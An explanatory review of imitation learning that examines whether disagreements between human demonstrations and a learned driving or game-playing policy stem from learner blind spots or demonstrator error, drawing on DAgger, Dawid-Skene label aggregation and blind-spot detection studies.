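# Learner Weakness or Demonstrator Error: How Imitation Learning Interprets Disagreements Between Human Demonstrations and a Learned Policy

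## What a mismatch between a demonstration and a policy can mean

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task from a person's examples, so that a programmer doesn't have to write the behaviour by hand. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count the ALVINN driving project at Carnegie Mellon University among its earliest successes. ALVINN's neural network, which had one hidden layer of five units, turned camera images into driving actions and took a vehicle across North America. Engineers have since used imitation learning for helicopter aerobatics, surgical knot-tying and four-legged walking. In all of these, the machine will sometimes act differently from the person, which may mean that the machine has more to learn, that the person made a mistake, or neither.

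*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses the running example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator with ordinary traffic but no emergency vehicles. On a real road with an ambulance close by, the car confidently drives on, while a human driver pulls over.

A *state* is the situation at a given moment, and its *features* are the measurable facts that describe it, such as the lane or the distance to the next vehicle. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that maps what the car observes to the action it takes. The human driver is the *demonstrator*, and a *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and her actions in them. The ambulance causes an *action mismatch*, meaning that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's.

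How much a mismatch matters depends on where each action leads. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward expected from taking it in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose pulling over has a Q-value of 100 and driving on has 20 (the figures are invented). Then the car has made a serious error. On an empty two-lane road the left lane might score 99 and the right lane 100, and nobody should care which one the car picks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accordingly treat an action as *acceptable* if its Q-value lies within some margin δ of the best one. Their follow-up paper, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, defines a *blind spot* as a region of states with systematic, costly errors, where

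Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, π(s)) > ε.

Here π\* is the best possible policy, Q\* gives its Q-values, π is the policy being checked and ε is a threshold. The same formula applies to a human's blind spots, with the human's policy in place of π. But nobody has Q\* for a real road, and anyone who did could use it to pick the right action without demonstrations.

### How behaviour cloning and DAgger treat a mismatch

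*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as supervised learning. It takes each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer, and training selects the policy with the least average disagreement with those answers over the states the demonstrator visited.

Once a cloned policy drives the car, its own actions affect which states it meets next, so a small error can carry it into states that no demonstration covers, where further errors are more likely. This gap between training states and encountered states is called *covariate shift*. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as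 T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that excess is 10, compared with 0.1 if it grew in proportion to T. They also found that in a kart-racing game, a controller cloned from human-steered laps kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were similar and did not teach it to recover.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
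2. That policy runs. In early rounds the expert may control some share of the steps.
3. The expert labels every state reached with the action that she would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole set, and the cycle repeats.

After 15 rounds, with about 1,000 labelled states per round, the kart never left the track. In theory, the extra cost now grows roughly as uTε, with ε measured on the states the policies reach. Here u is the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the total future cost if the expert takes over again immediately afterwards, which makes it a Q-value gap with costs in place of rewards. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that such bounds rest on assumptions and give no guarantees for a finite amount of data.

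The four steps don't allow for a wrong label. Training minimises disagreement with the expert, so every mismatch counts as the policy's error. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, write that such algorithms assume an expert who can supply the optimal action in any state. That assumption is reasonable for some experts. In a second experiment by Ross and colleagues, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that DAgger's expert was usually another algorithm, because labelling every state is too much work for a person.

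People do worse at labelling a robot's attempts afterwards than at demonstrating the task. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations by game controller succeeded about 60% of the time. When 40 of the 60 were replaced with DAgger-style labels, which the students added afterwards to videos of the robot's own attempts, success was about 40%. Part of the gap may come from the awkward states the robot reached, which are harder to learn from. But labels can disagree with a person's own demonstrations even when no learned policy is involved. When five of the students labelled recordings of their own driving of the arm, the labels correlated with the controls they had applied at only 0.60 for rotation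 and 0.22 for translation.

### Six explanations and the repair for each

**The policy lacks or ignores a feature.** In the 2018 version of the driving example, the car has no feature that distinguishes an ambulance from other traffic, so two different real states look identical to it. More simulator training cannot help. Retraining on the human's label does more harm than good, because a policy that cannot separate the two states must either stop in ordinary traffic or keep driving past ambulances. The car needs the missing feature and, until someone adds it, a way to hand over control in likely blind spots. In the 2019 version, the sensors register the ambulance, but nothing in the simulator made it matter, so the policy learned to disregard it. An *ignored feature* like this is easier to fix because the data already contain it.

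A policy can also rely on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera image includes the brake light on its own dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a cloned policy can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking only when the light is already on, but on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians. The paper also reprints figures from a driving study in a video game that compared policies with and without the car's recent path as an extra input. The policy with the extra input predicted held-out human actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, lower being better) but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). A policy can therefore match demonstrations more closely and still drive worse. The paper proposes training policies on many different subsets of the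 features and finding the right subset through expert queries or trial runs.

**The policy has the features it needs but trained badly.** Here more or better-placed demonstrations help. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, list states that nobody demonstrated among the standard failures of teaching, and trace poor teaching partly to people's misjudging what the robot has learned so far. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, separate the cases by what they require:

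- If the model is flexible enough to represent the expert's policy, more recordings will do.
- If it is not, but the expert visits every state that the learner will reach, the existing recordings plus a simulator can suffice.
- If the expert never visits some of those states, only fresh labels from the expert help.

They also argue that the brake-light failure came from too little data or too limited a model, rather than a causal problem, because every variable in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues was observable. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who wrongly suspects a missing feature will add inputs, which can make the policy worse. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several benchmark tasks, the cloned policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed outright.

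**The demonstrator slipped.** A *slip* is a random error that does not depend on the state, such as a hand jerking on the wheel. The sensible responses are to ask again or to give the label less weight. Searching for a missing feature to explain a slip wastes effort and may turn up a spurious one. Retraining on slips does less harm than one might expect, provided there is plenty of data. Laskey and colleagues replaced labels with random ones at a rate of 0.3 in a simulated grid world, and both cloning and DAgger still reached the supervisor's level, but more slowly. However, that test used a small world and corrupted only the labels. For the general case, *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning from a noisy expert's recordings alone can require a number of samples exponential in the length of the task.

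**The demonstrator errs systematically.** She makes the same error whenever a certain kind of state comes up. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, imagine a driver who is uneasy on highways among large trucks, where the simulator-trained car does well. Averaging over more of her labels makes matters worse here because each repeated error looks like confirmation, and DAgger would train her error into a policy that had been right. It helps to use a source that does not share the habit, or to leave the policy in control in those states.

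**The demonstrator has unrecorded information.** The driver hears a siren and slows down before any camera picks up the ambulance, so the data contain no reason for the slowdown. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of an imitator that cannot observe the speed limit the expert obeys, and concludes that imitation is then impossible. This resembles a missing feature, except that the fact appears nowhere in the recording, so somebody has to ask the demonstrator or install a microphone. Deleting the slowdown as a mistake throws away correct behaviour. Training on it without the siren leaves the policy to brake at unpredictable moments, or to associate braking with whatever happened to be in view.

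**Both actions are acceptable.** In this case, neither the policy nor the demonstration needs correcting. A system that treats such states as blind spots will keep requesting help it does not need. Forcing the policy to learn a single answer can also cause errors. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error steers for the middle. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2018) have the expert review each mismatched action and say whether it would have been acceptable. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) reviews some newer methods that learn a *set* of desired actions from each human correction instead of a single right answer.

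### Why counting mismatches does not settle the matter

Suppose there are 1,000 states with two possible actions in each, one right and one wrong. The policy is wrong in 20 of them. The human slips at random in 5% of all states. With only two actions, a mismatch occurs when exactly one party is wrong:

| | Human right | Human slips |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy right (980 states)** | 931 matches | 49 mismatches |
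| **Policy wrong (20 states)** | 19 mismatches | 1 match |

Of the 68 expected mismatches, 49 (72%) are human slips, so it would usually be wrong to count a mismatch as a learner error. If the policy copied every human label, it would go from 20 wrong states to 50. In one other state, the human and the policy choose the same wrong action, so comparing their actions cannot reveal the error.

If the policy's error rate is p and the human's is h, the mismatch rate is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h, which stays the same when p and h are swapped. Over 1,000 states, a policy that is wrong in 5% of them and a human who is wrong in 2% produce 68 mismatches, 49 of which are the policy's fault. With the error rates swapped, there are still 68 mismatches, but only 19 are the policy's fault. A policy that is wrong in 68 states also produces 68 mismatches if the human makes no errors, so the mismatch count alone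 can't show how many are the policy's fault.

The formula implies that most mismatches are the policy's errors when p is larger than h, and the human's when p is smaller. Early in training, when the policy is wrong in 200 states and the human slips in 5% of states, only 17% of mismatches are slips. Once the policy is wrong in only 5 states, 91% are. The convention that the expert is always right is therefore a decent approximation at the start, but it gets steadily worse as the policy improves.

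Distinguishing the cases requires evidence beyond the number of mismatches. A second label from the same person is the easiest to get. If slips are independent, asking again in the 68 states would resolve about 47 of the 49 mismatches caused by slips, while about 18 of the 19 caused by policy errors would remain. However, a person who makes a systematic error would repeat it. Mismatches concentrated in states with a feature the policy ignores suggest that the policy is at fault, and the 2019 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues bases its labelling rule on that idea. Unlike action labels, outcomes such as a collision or a safe arrival provide evidence about the Q-values themselves. Labels from other people can reveal a habit peculiar to one driver, and researchers have standard measures of how far agreement exceeds chance, but drivers who all share a habit will agree and still be wrong.

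## Two video games: combining repeated noisy labels to find where an agent is wrong

Several labels for the same situation are better evidence of who is at fault than a single mismatch, provided the labels' error rates can be estimated. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this approach on two small video games. They collected repeated labels for each situation that a game-playing agent could distinguish, estimated the error rates from the labels alone, and trained a model to predict where the agent needed help. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to demonstrators and agents that do not play optimally. A computer program played the human's role throughout both studies.

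### When an observation is a blind spot

The agent learns a policy, π_sim, in a simulator. In the "real" world, it receives each state s as an *observation* o, which leaves out the features that the simulator lacked. An *oracle*, meaning whoever gives the feedback, perceives the full state. The oracle has an optimal policy that it can demonstrate, and a function A(s, a) that returns 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. An observation o is a blind spot if

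A(s, π_sim(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that produces o.

An observation counts as a blind spot no matter how rarely the bad case comes up. In the ambulance example, it is a blind spot even if 99 out of 100 vehicles that look the same to the car are delivery vans. This definition suits tasks where one error could be a catastrophe, but it makes some blind spots very hard to find.

The method estimates the probability that each observation is a blind spot, but does not change the policy. If the probability is high enough, the agent asks the oracle what to do. The method can cover unlabelled observations only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

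### Two kinds of label noise

*State-representation noise* arises because the oracle judges the real state, while the agent can only attach the label to its observation. The van gets a 0 and the ambulance gets a 1, but the agent attaches both labels to the same observation. One true 1 is enough to prove that the observation is a blind spot, while 0s only make that less likely. Suppose that 10% of observations are blind spots and that the bad case turns up one time in ten at each of them (invented figures). It then takes 23 zeros in a row to bring the probability of a blind spot below 1%.

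*Action-mismatch noise* arises when the agent only observes the oracle's action and isn't told whether its own was acceptable. The agent records a 1 whenever the two actions differ, even if its own was acceptable, which makes safe observations look like blind spots. State-representation noise has the opposite effect of making blind spots look safe.

The studies compared five kinds of feedback. State-representation noise affects all of them, and action-mismatch noise affects the two that rely on raw mismatches.

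| Feedback | What determines the states | What the agent records as a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, verdicts | A random draw | An action of its own that the oracle rejects |
| Random states, mismatches | A random draw | Any action that differs from the oracle's |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | The oracle's play | Any action that differs from the oracle's |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | The oracle's play | A differing action that the oracle rejects on review |
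| Corrections | The agent's play, until the oracle interrupts | An action that the oracle interrupts |

Random sampling is there for comparison only, since nobody would teach a task by judging situations drawn at random.

### How the Dawid-Skene algorithm combines the labels

The method for combining labels comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), whose *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* showed how to estimate the error rates of the people who record a fact about a patient when nobody knows the true answer. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the method to labels from several AI annotators, each with its own error rates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues have a single oracle, so they apply one set of error rates to all the labels.

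The algorithm needs two things. The *prior* is the share of observations that are blind spots. The *confusion matrix* gives the probability of each label for each true class, which here comes down to two numbers: P(1 | blind spot) and P(1 | safe). With these in hand, Bayes' rule does the rest. Take an observation with the labels 1, 1, 0, a prior of 0.1, P(1 | blind spot) = 0.7 and P(1 | safe) = 0.15:

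- Blind spot: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0147
- Safe: 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.0172

The probability of a blind spot is 0.0147 / (0.0147 + 0.0172), or about 0.46. A majority vote would classify this observation as a blind spot, but the algorithm rates it as slightly more likely to be safe, because blind spots are rare and safe observations are sometimes labeled 1. One more label of 1 would raise the probability to 0.80, and one more 0 would lower it to 0.23.

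In practice nobody has the prior or the confusion matrix, so the algorithm estimates them together with the true classes. The general technique is *expectation-maximisation*, or EM, which alternates between two steps:

1. To begin, set each observation's probability of being a blind spot to its share of 1s.
2. In the maximisation step, treat those probabilities as if they were correct. Their average is the new prior. To get P(1 | blind spot), take the share of 1s among all labels, weighting each observation by its probability of being a blind spot. For P(1 | safe), weight by the probability of being safe.
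3. In the expectation step, use Bayes' rule with the new numbers to recompute every observation's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose ten observations have three labels each. Seven are labelled 0, 0, 0, and the other three are labelled 1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 0; and 1, 0, 0. The first maximisation step gives a prior of 0.2, P(1 | blind spot) = 0.78 and P(1 | safe) = 0.06. The expectation step then raises the blind-spot probability of the observation with two 1s from 0.67 to 0.92 and lowers that of the observation with one 1 from 0.33 to 0.16. In the earlier example, the labels 1, 1, 0 gave a probability of only 0.46. The probability is higher here because false alarms are rarer in this data and blind spots are more common.

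Without action-mismatch noise, a safe observation can never receive a 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix P(1 | safe) at 0, so a single 1 is enough to identify an observation as a blind spot, and the algorithm only has to estimate the prior and P(1 | blind spot). With raw mismatches, both classes can receive both labels, so the algorithm has to estimate P(1 | safe) as well.

The method needs repeated labels for the same observations. With one label per observation, the data give only the overall share of 1s, which countless combinations of prior and error rates could produce. Even with many labels, swapping the names of the two classes, along with their error rates, would fit the data equally well. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies the algorithm to a single AI model that labels each pathology slide once per view, resolves this ambiguity by starting from an earlier belief about each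 slide. The blind-spot studies resolve it by initially treating observations with more 1s as more likely to be blind spots.

*BayesPath* also gives repeated labels less weight than the standard algorithm does. It counts all the votes on a slide as one observation's worth of evidence, whereas the standard algorithm treats the labels as independent given the true class. With this weighting, the worked example gives 0.18 instead of 0.46. Labels from neighbouring moments of one game are hardly independent either, so the standard algorithm may well be overconfident about them.

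After combining the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a *random forest*, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict labels for observations that have none. Because blind spots are rare, they repeat those examples in the training data. They then use a held-out 30% of the data to choose the probability above which the agent asks for help, so that the share of observations flagged matches the estimated prior. An error in the prior therefore makes the agent ask for help too often or too rarely.

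### Tests in Catcher and Flappy Bird

In Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen, and the agent slides a paddle left or right to catch it. The simulator has only good fruit, and the reward is higher the closer the paddle is to it. In the "real" version, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent should keep away from bad fruit and loses 100 points whenever it is directly underneath. The agent's features include the fruit's position but not its type, so the classifier can generalise from position.

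In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The simulator rewards flying high and swooping down at the last moment. In the "real" version, some pipes are copper, and flying high near one loses the agent 100 points. The agent can't detect what a pipe is made of.

The team trained a second agent on the full "real" game and used its Q-values to build the oracle. A *strict* oracle accepts only the best action. A *lenient* one also accepts actions whose Q-values fall below the best action's by less than a cutoff. They ranked every possible mistake in the game by the size of this gap and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird. Leniency reduces the number of blind spots but makes harmless mismatches more common.

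The F1-score combines precision (the share of flagged observations that really are blind spots) with recall (the share of blind spots that the model flags), and 1 is perfect. These are the scores in Catcher, where "seen" observations are those with oracle feedback:

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, verdicts | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
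| Random states, mismatches | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With random sampling, raw mismatches worked at least as well as direct verdicts, even with a lenient oracle. The algorithm evidently handles action-mismatch noise when the labels are spread evenly over the game. It also clearly beat a majority vote on this data, because most labels are 0, so a vote labels nearly everything safe. With demonstrations from a lenient oracle, however, the algorithm did no better than a majority vote. This is the most realistic mismatch condition, because people usually demonstrate whole tasks and tolerate small deviations.

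### Why demonstrations miss the dangerous states

The fall from 0.997 to 0.487 occurs because the labels cover only states the demonstrator visits. A good Catcher player moves away from bad fruit, so the recordings show the paddle near good fruit and far from bad fruit. The agent was trained to approach all fruit, so it will end up under bad fruit, where the demonstrator never goes. In Flappy Bird, the demonstrator is already flying low by the time it reaches a copper pipe.

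This probably also explains the low scores on observations that do appear in the recordings. The observation "paddle under a falling fruit" is common in demonstrations, but the fruit is nearly always good, so the observation collects 0s. It is still a blind spot, because the same observation with bad fruit loses the agent 100 points. The algorithm assumes that a blind spot produces 1s at some typical rate, but a skilled demonstrator's choices keep that rate close to zero for the most dangerous observations, and more demonstrations by the same player would only add more 0s.

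When collecting corrections, the agent follows its own path until the oracle interrupts. A strict oracle interrupts every departure from the best action, which keeps the agent on much the same path as a demonstration, so strict corrections and demonstrations get similar scores. A lenient oracle lets the agent drift closer to the danger before interrupting, and the F1-score on seen observations is 0.636, three times as high as for demonstrations with raw mismatches.

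The reviewed demonstrations are the surprise in these results. A review removes all the action-mismatch noise, yet with a lenient oracle it lowered the score from 0.209 to 0.084. It did more damage still when the agent used its model to ask for help during play. Flappy Bird gave these results with a lenient oracle:

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
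| Always | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −316.17 | 0% |
| Model from demonstrations, mismatches | −186.46 | 23% |
| Model from demonstrations, reviewed | −373.46 | 5% |
| Model from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |

The agent with reviewed labels did worse than one that never queried the oracle. On review, the oracle had correctly marked the early part of the flight as safe, so the agent made no queries there. It flew high, as it had learned to in the simulator, and reached states that no demonstration covered, where the model had no data to trigger a query either. Without the review, false alarms in the early part had made the agent query the oracle, whose answers kept it on the safe path. The raw mismatches were inaccurate labels of which actions were acceptable, but they were useful warnings that the agent was about to leave the states covered by demonstrations. Correcting labels without collecting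 any from the dangerous states may therefore make an agent less safe.

With corrections, the agent recovered about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking at 14% of steps. But corrections leave some states unlabelled, because the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches the worst ones. An agent that starts a game close to a bad fruit therefore has no labels for its surroundings. To confirm this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent run without interruption while the oracle only labelled its actions. Performance in Catcher became much better, but nobody could collect data this way with a real car.

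The safer alternative estimates where each action leads and copies every label of 1 a few steps forward, onto observations the agent would have reached had the oracle not intervened. This wrongly marks some safe observations, but it brought the reward in Catcher to about the level of the uninterrupted runs. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also raised the reward in both games.

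### A demonstrator who varies between acceptable actions

The 2020 study also tested what happens when the demonstrator isn't optimal. Its "suboptimal" oracle picks at random among the acceptable actions in each state. It therefore never makes a serious error, and the test concerns harmless variety more than human mistakes. The agent could be suboptimal too, after a shortened period of training in the simulator. Each combination in Catcher had 50,000 labels:

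| Demonstrator | Agent's training | Label accuracy | F1, seen | Reward with oracle on call | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Full | 0.477 | 0.134 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Varied | Full | 0.929 | 0.628 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Shortened | 0.388 | 0.333 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Varied | Shortened | 0.944 | 0.481 | 17.7 | 9% |

Label accuracy is the share of observations that the Dawid-Skene algorithm classifies correctly. It rose from 0.477 to 0.929 when the demonstrator began to vary its actions, which seems odd because variety produces more harmless mismatches.

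This happens because the algorithm sorts observations into two groups, while optimal demonstrations produce three. On the left half of the screen, where all fruit is good, the agent and the demonstrator always act alike, so every label is 0 (no mismatch). On the right half, some observations are safe because the agent's action is acceptable even though it differs from the best one, and these get a mixture of 0s and 1s. The blind spots also get a mixture. The algorithm separated the observations with no mismatches from all the others, and so grouped many safe observations with the blind spots. A varied demonstrator sometimes disagrees with the agent on the left half as well. All the safe observations then have a moderate share of 1s and the blind spots have a much larger one, so the algorithm divides them correctly. This requires many labels, and with few, the varied demonstrator gave lower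 accuracy than the optimal one.

Reward, however, fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm now sorted observations well, but it underestimated the prior, which affects the agent's threshold for asking. Requests fell from 29% of steps to 15%, and the agent went under bad fruit without asking. More labels made this worse because they increased the algorithm's confidence in an estimate that was too low. With the optimal demonstrator, the many false alarms had protected the agent by making it ask more often.

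Given a random blind spot and a random safe observation, the classifier trained on varied demonstrations ranked the blind spot as riskier 96% of the time, compared with 60% for the classifier trained on optimal demonstrations. With the true prior, which nobody would have in practice, varied demonstrations also led to a much higher reward. A workable compromise was to collect a third of the labels from optimal demonstrations, to estimate a cautious prior, and the rest from varied ones, to sort the observations. This gave a much higher reward than varied demonstrations alone.

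According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, relaxing both optimality assumptions improved the models' performance. The classification scores did improve, but the reward with both assumptions relaxed was 17.7, well below the original 44.9. The highest reward, 53.9, came from an undertrained agent that asked for help at half of all steps. An undertrained agent also stands to lose less reward in this game because it moves towards bad fruit less reliably.

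### How real people differ from the simulated oracle

Ramakrishnan and colleagues left tests with real users to future work, where they expected fewer labels and corrections that arrive late because human reflexes are slow. Their 2019 follow-up allows for a human who makes errors. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) keep corrections, verdicts and mismatches as separate feedback formats. The robot chooses where to ask and in which format by weighing the information it expects against the human's effort. However, they assume that the feedback is accurate and treat every mismatched action as unacceptable, so their model leaves out action-mismatch noise. Their tests were also in simulation.

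Robots that call for help have become practical. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a detector that requests human control when failure looks likely, so one person can look after several robots without watching them constantly. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports catching 91% of failures with an alarm that goes off only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also uncertain. Such an alarm can miss a blind spot caused by a missing feature. If an ambulance produces the same observation as a van, the observation is familiar and the policy is confident. Human labels are still needed in these cases, so it matters how people give them.

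In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 time steps. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, whereas the simulated oracle in the blind-spot studies interrupts when a single action has too low a Q-value. The value of the robot's action, relative to the best available, was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. A model of this behavior makes an interruption more likely when the value of the robot's situation has risen by less than some threshold over the last k steps. It ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people did. The study had only eight participants, and the values come from a trained reference model that may be inaccurate, but the finding fits other evidence. *FailureSpot* (2026), a study of robot failures,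 lists repeated ineffective actions, such as grasping again and again, among three recurring patterns.

A human interruption is therefore a response to a stretch of behaviour, and the action just before it may have been good. This breaks the rule that a safe observation never receives a 1. If a method assumes that rule, a single misplaced interruption permanently marks a safe observation as a blind spot. The absence of an interruption is also weak evidence, since people let a poor action pass if the robot seems to be making progress.

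The corrections were also worse than the oracle's. By the reference values, people's corrective actions were worse than those in their demonstrations. In the states where people had intervened, the fully trained policy chose different actions with values at least as high. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to different but workable solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A robot that copied every correction would switch between these solutions.

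The timing of corrections also affects what a policy learns from them. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares people who took over after an error with people who took over before one. Over 120 successful runs each, policies trained on the late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, and those trained on the early ones made 21. Early corrections therefore give cleaner training data, but they also keep the robot out of the states it would have reached without the takeover. This is why the agent in Catcher had no labels near the bad fruit.

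## Using the features a policy ignores to decide who is at fault

The blind-spot studies of 2018 and 2020 assume that the person giving feedback never makes a serious error, so every harmful mismatch is the agent's fault. Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2019 paper, where the human makes random errors and also has blind spots, so either party could be at fault. Their method looks for features that the human responds to and the agent ignores. It attributes a mismatch to the agent if such a feature is present and to the human otherwise.

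### Three worlds and a car that ignores ambulances

The agent trains in a *simulator*, the human gives her demonstrations in a *demonstration world*, and the two later share control in the *real world*. The simulator and the demonstration world each cover only part of what the real world contains. In the driving example, the simulator has cars and trucks but no ambulances. The human demonstrates on roads where she is comfortable, which have ambulances but no large trucks or vans. Real roads have all of these, so the agent will meet ambulances it has never practiced with, and the human will meet trucks she has little practice with.

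Let F be the set of all features that the agent's sensors register. During training, the agent learned to use only a subset, F_a, because the other features had no effect on its reward in the simulator. Some of the unused features, such as the colour of the trees, don't matter on real roads either, but others, such as the presence of an ambulance, do. In her doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, Ramakrishnan (2019) describes this use of only some features as selective attention and distinguishes it from being unable to observe a feature at all.

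Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the agent acts optimally in every simulator state and that its real-world errors come only from features it ignores. So when no important feature is missing from a state, the agent is right, and a human who acts differently is either wrong or has picked an equally good action. The inference that a human is right when she responds to a feature the agent ignores is weaker, because these assumptions don't guarantee it.

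### Finding the missing features

The method first clones the human by fitting a *logistic regression* to the demonstrations. The regression gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability for each action. This produces an estimated human policy, π̂_h, and a list of the features with non-zero weights, F̂_h. A plain logistic regression rarely gives a weight of exactly zero, so this step presumably uses a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Tree colour should be left off this list because it doesn't help predict what the driver does. An alarm for unfamiliar situations would not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so it would go off in every real state if the simulator had green trees and the real world had red ones.

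Some of the selected features will duplicate information that the agent already uses. Suppose the agent measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, while the regression has picked out a camera-based car detector. The detector predicts the human's braking, but the agent isn't missing anything. A greedy elimination removes such duplicates:

1. Train a model to predict the demonstrated actions from F_a and F̂_h together, and record its accuracy.
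2. For each feature in F̂_h that the agent doesn't already use, remove it, retrain the model and measure the accuracy again.
3. If the best of these results is no worse than the original accuracy, discard the feature whose removal produced it. Choose at random between ties.
4. Repeat until every further removal would lower the accuracy.

The remaining features are called the *missing features*, F̂_m. In a hypothetical example, the full model predicts 92% of the driver's actions. It still predicts 92% without the camera-based car detector, so that feature is dropped, but only 85% without the ambulance feature, so that one is kept.

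Removing features one at a time can give wrong results if several of them matter only in combination. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this but report that enough features were kept in their experiments. The method may also discard rare features, including the dangerous ones it is supposed to find, because accuracy barely depends on them. If ambulances appear in 4 of 400 recorded states, ignoring them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

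### Assigning each mismatch

In every state s of the demonstrations, the method compares the agent's action with the one that the estimated human policy predicts. There is a mismatch if

π_a(φ(s)) ≠ π̂_h(φ(s)),

where π_a is the agent's policy and φ(s) stands for the values of the features in that state. A missing feature is *active* if its value is 1. This works because all the features in the experiments are yes-or-no facts, such as whether an ambulance is at a particular position in the lane to the left. The labels are then as follows:

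| Demonstration state | Label for the agent | Label for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Actions match | Safe | Safe |
| Mismatch, missing feature active | Blind spot | Safe |
| Mismatch, no missing feature active | Safe | Blind spot |

The last row covers what the method treats as random human error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues still label it a blind spot because a classifier will train on these labels later. If the human's errors correlate with some feature, the classifier can learn that pattern and has found a real blind spot. If the errors are scattered, they slightly raise the human's estimated risk everywhere, which favours giving control to the agent where neither party has a blind spot. For example, if a driver deviates at random from the best action in 20% of ordinary states and the agent makes no errors there, the method would have no reason to prefer the agent without these labels.

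The comparison uses the *estimated* human policy, not the action the human took. If a driver covers the same empty stretch of road 100 times and jerks the wheel left on five of them, the regression will predict "stay in lane" for all 100. The agent also stays in lane, so there is no mismatch. So with plenty of data, cloning filters out most slips before the rule applies. But it keeps habitual errors, because the regression fits an error the driver always makes as closely as it fits a correct action.

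The estimate can also create mismatches, because with few demonstrations the regression will sometimes predict actions that the driver would never take. If no missing feature is active, the method labels these mismatches as human error, although the error is in the model of the human.

### Finding the human's blind spots in the simulator

The demonstrations provide no rewards, but the simulator does, and the agent has learned Q-values there. The method takes each state from the agent's training, predicts the human's action with π̂_h, and computes how much worse that action is:

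ΔQ(s) = Q(s, π_a(φ(s))) − Q(s, π̂_h(φ(s))).

If the gap exceeds a threshold ε, the state is labelled a blind spot for the human; otherwise it is labelled safe for the human. Every simulator state is labelled safe for the agent. Suppose keeping clear of a truck is worth 90 and the human would move towards it, which is worth 10. The gap of 80 marks a human blind spot. If the human would instead choose a different free lane, worth 88, the gap of 2 falls below the threshold. Harmless differences therefore don't count against the human in the simulator, but they do count as an error by either the human or the agent in the demonstrations, where no Q-values are available.

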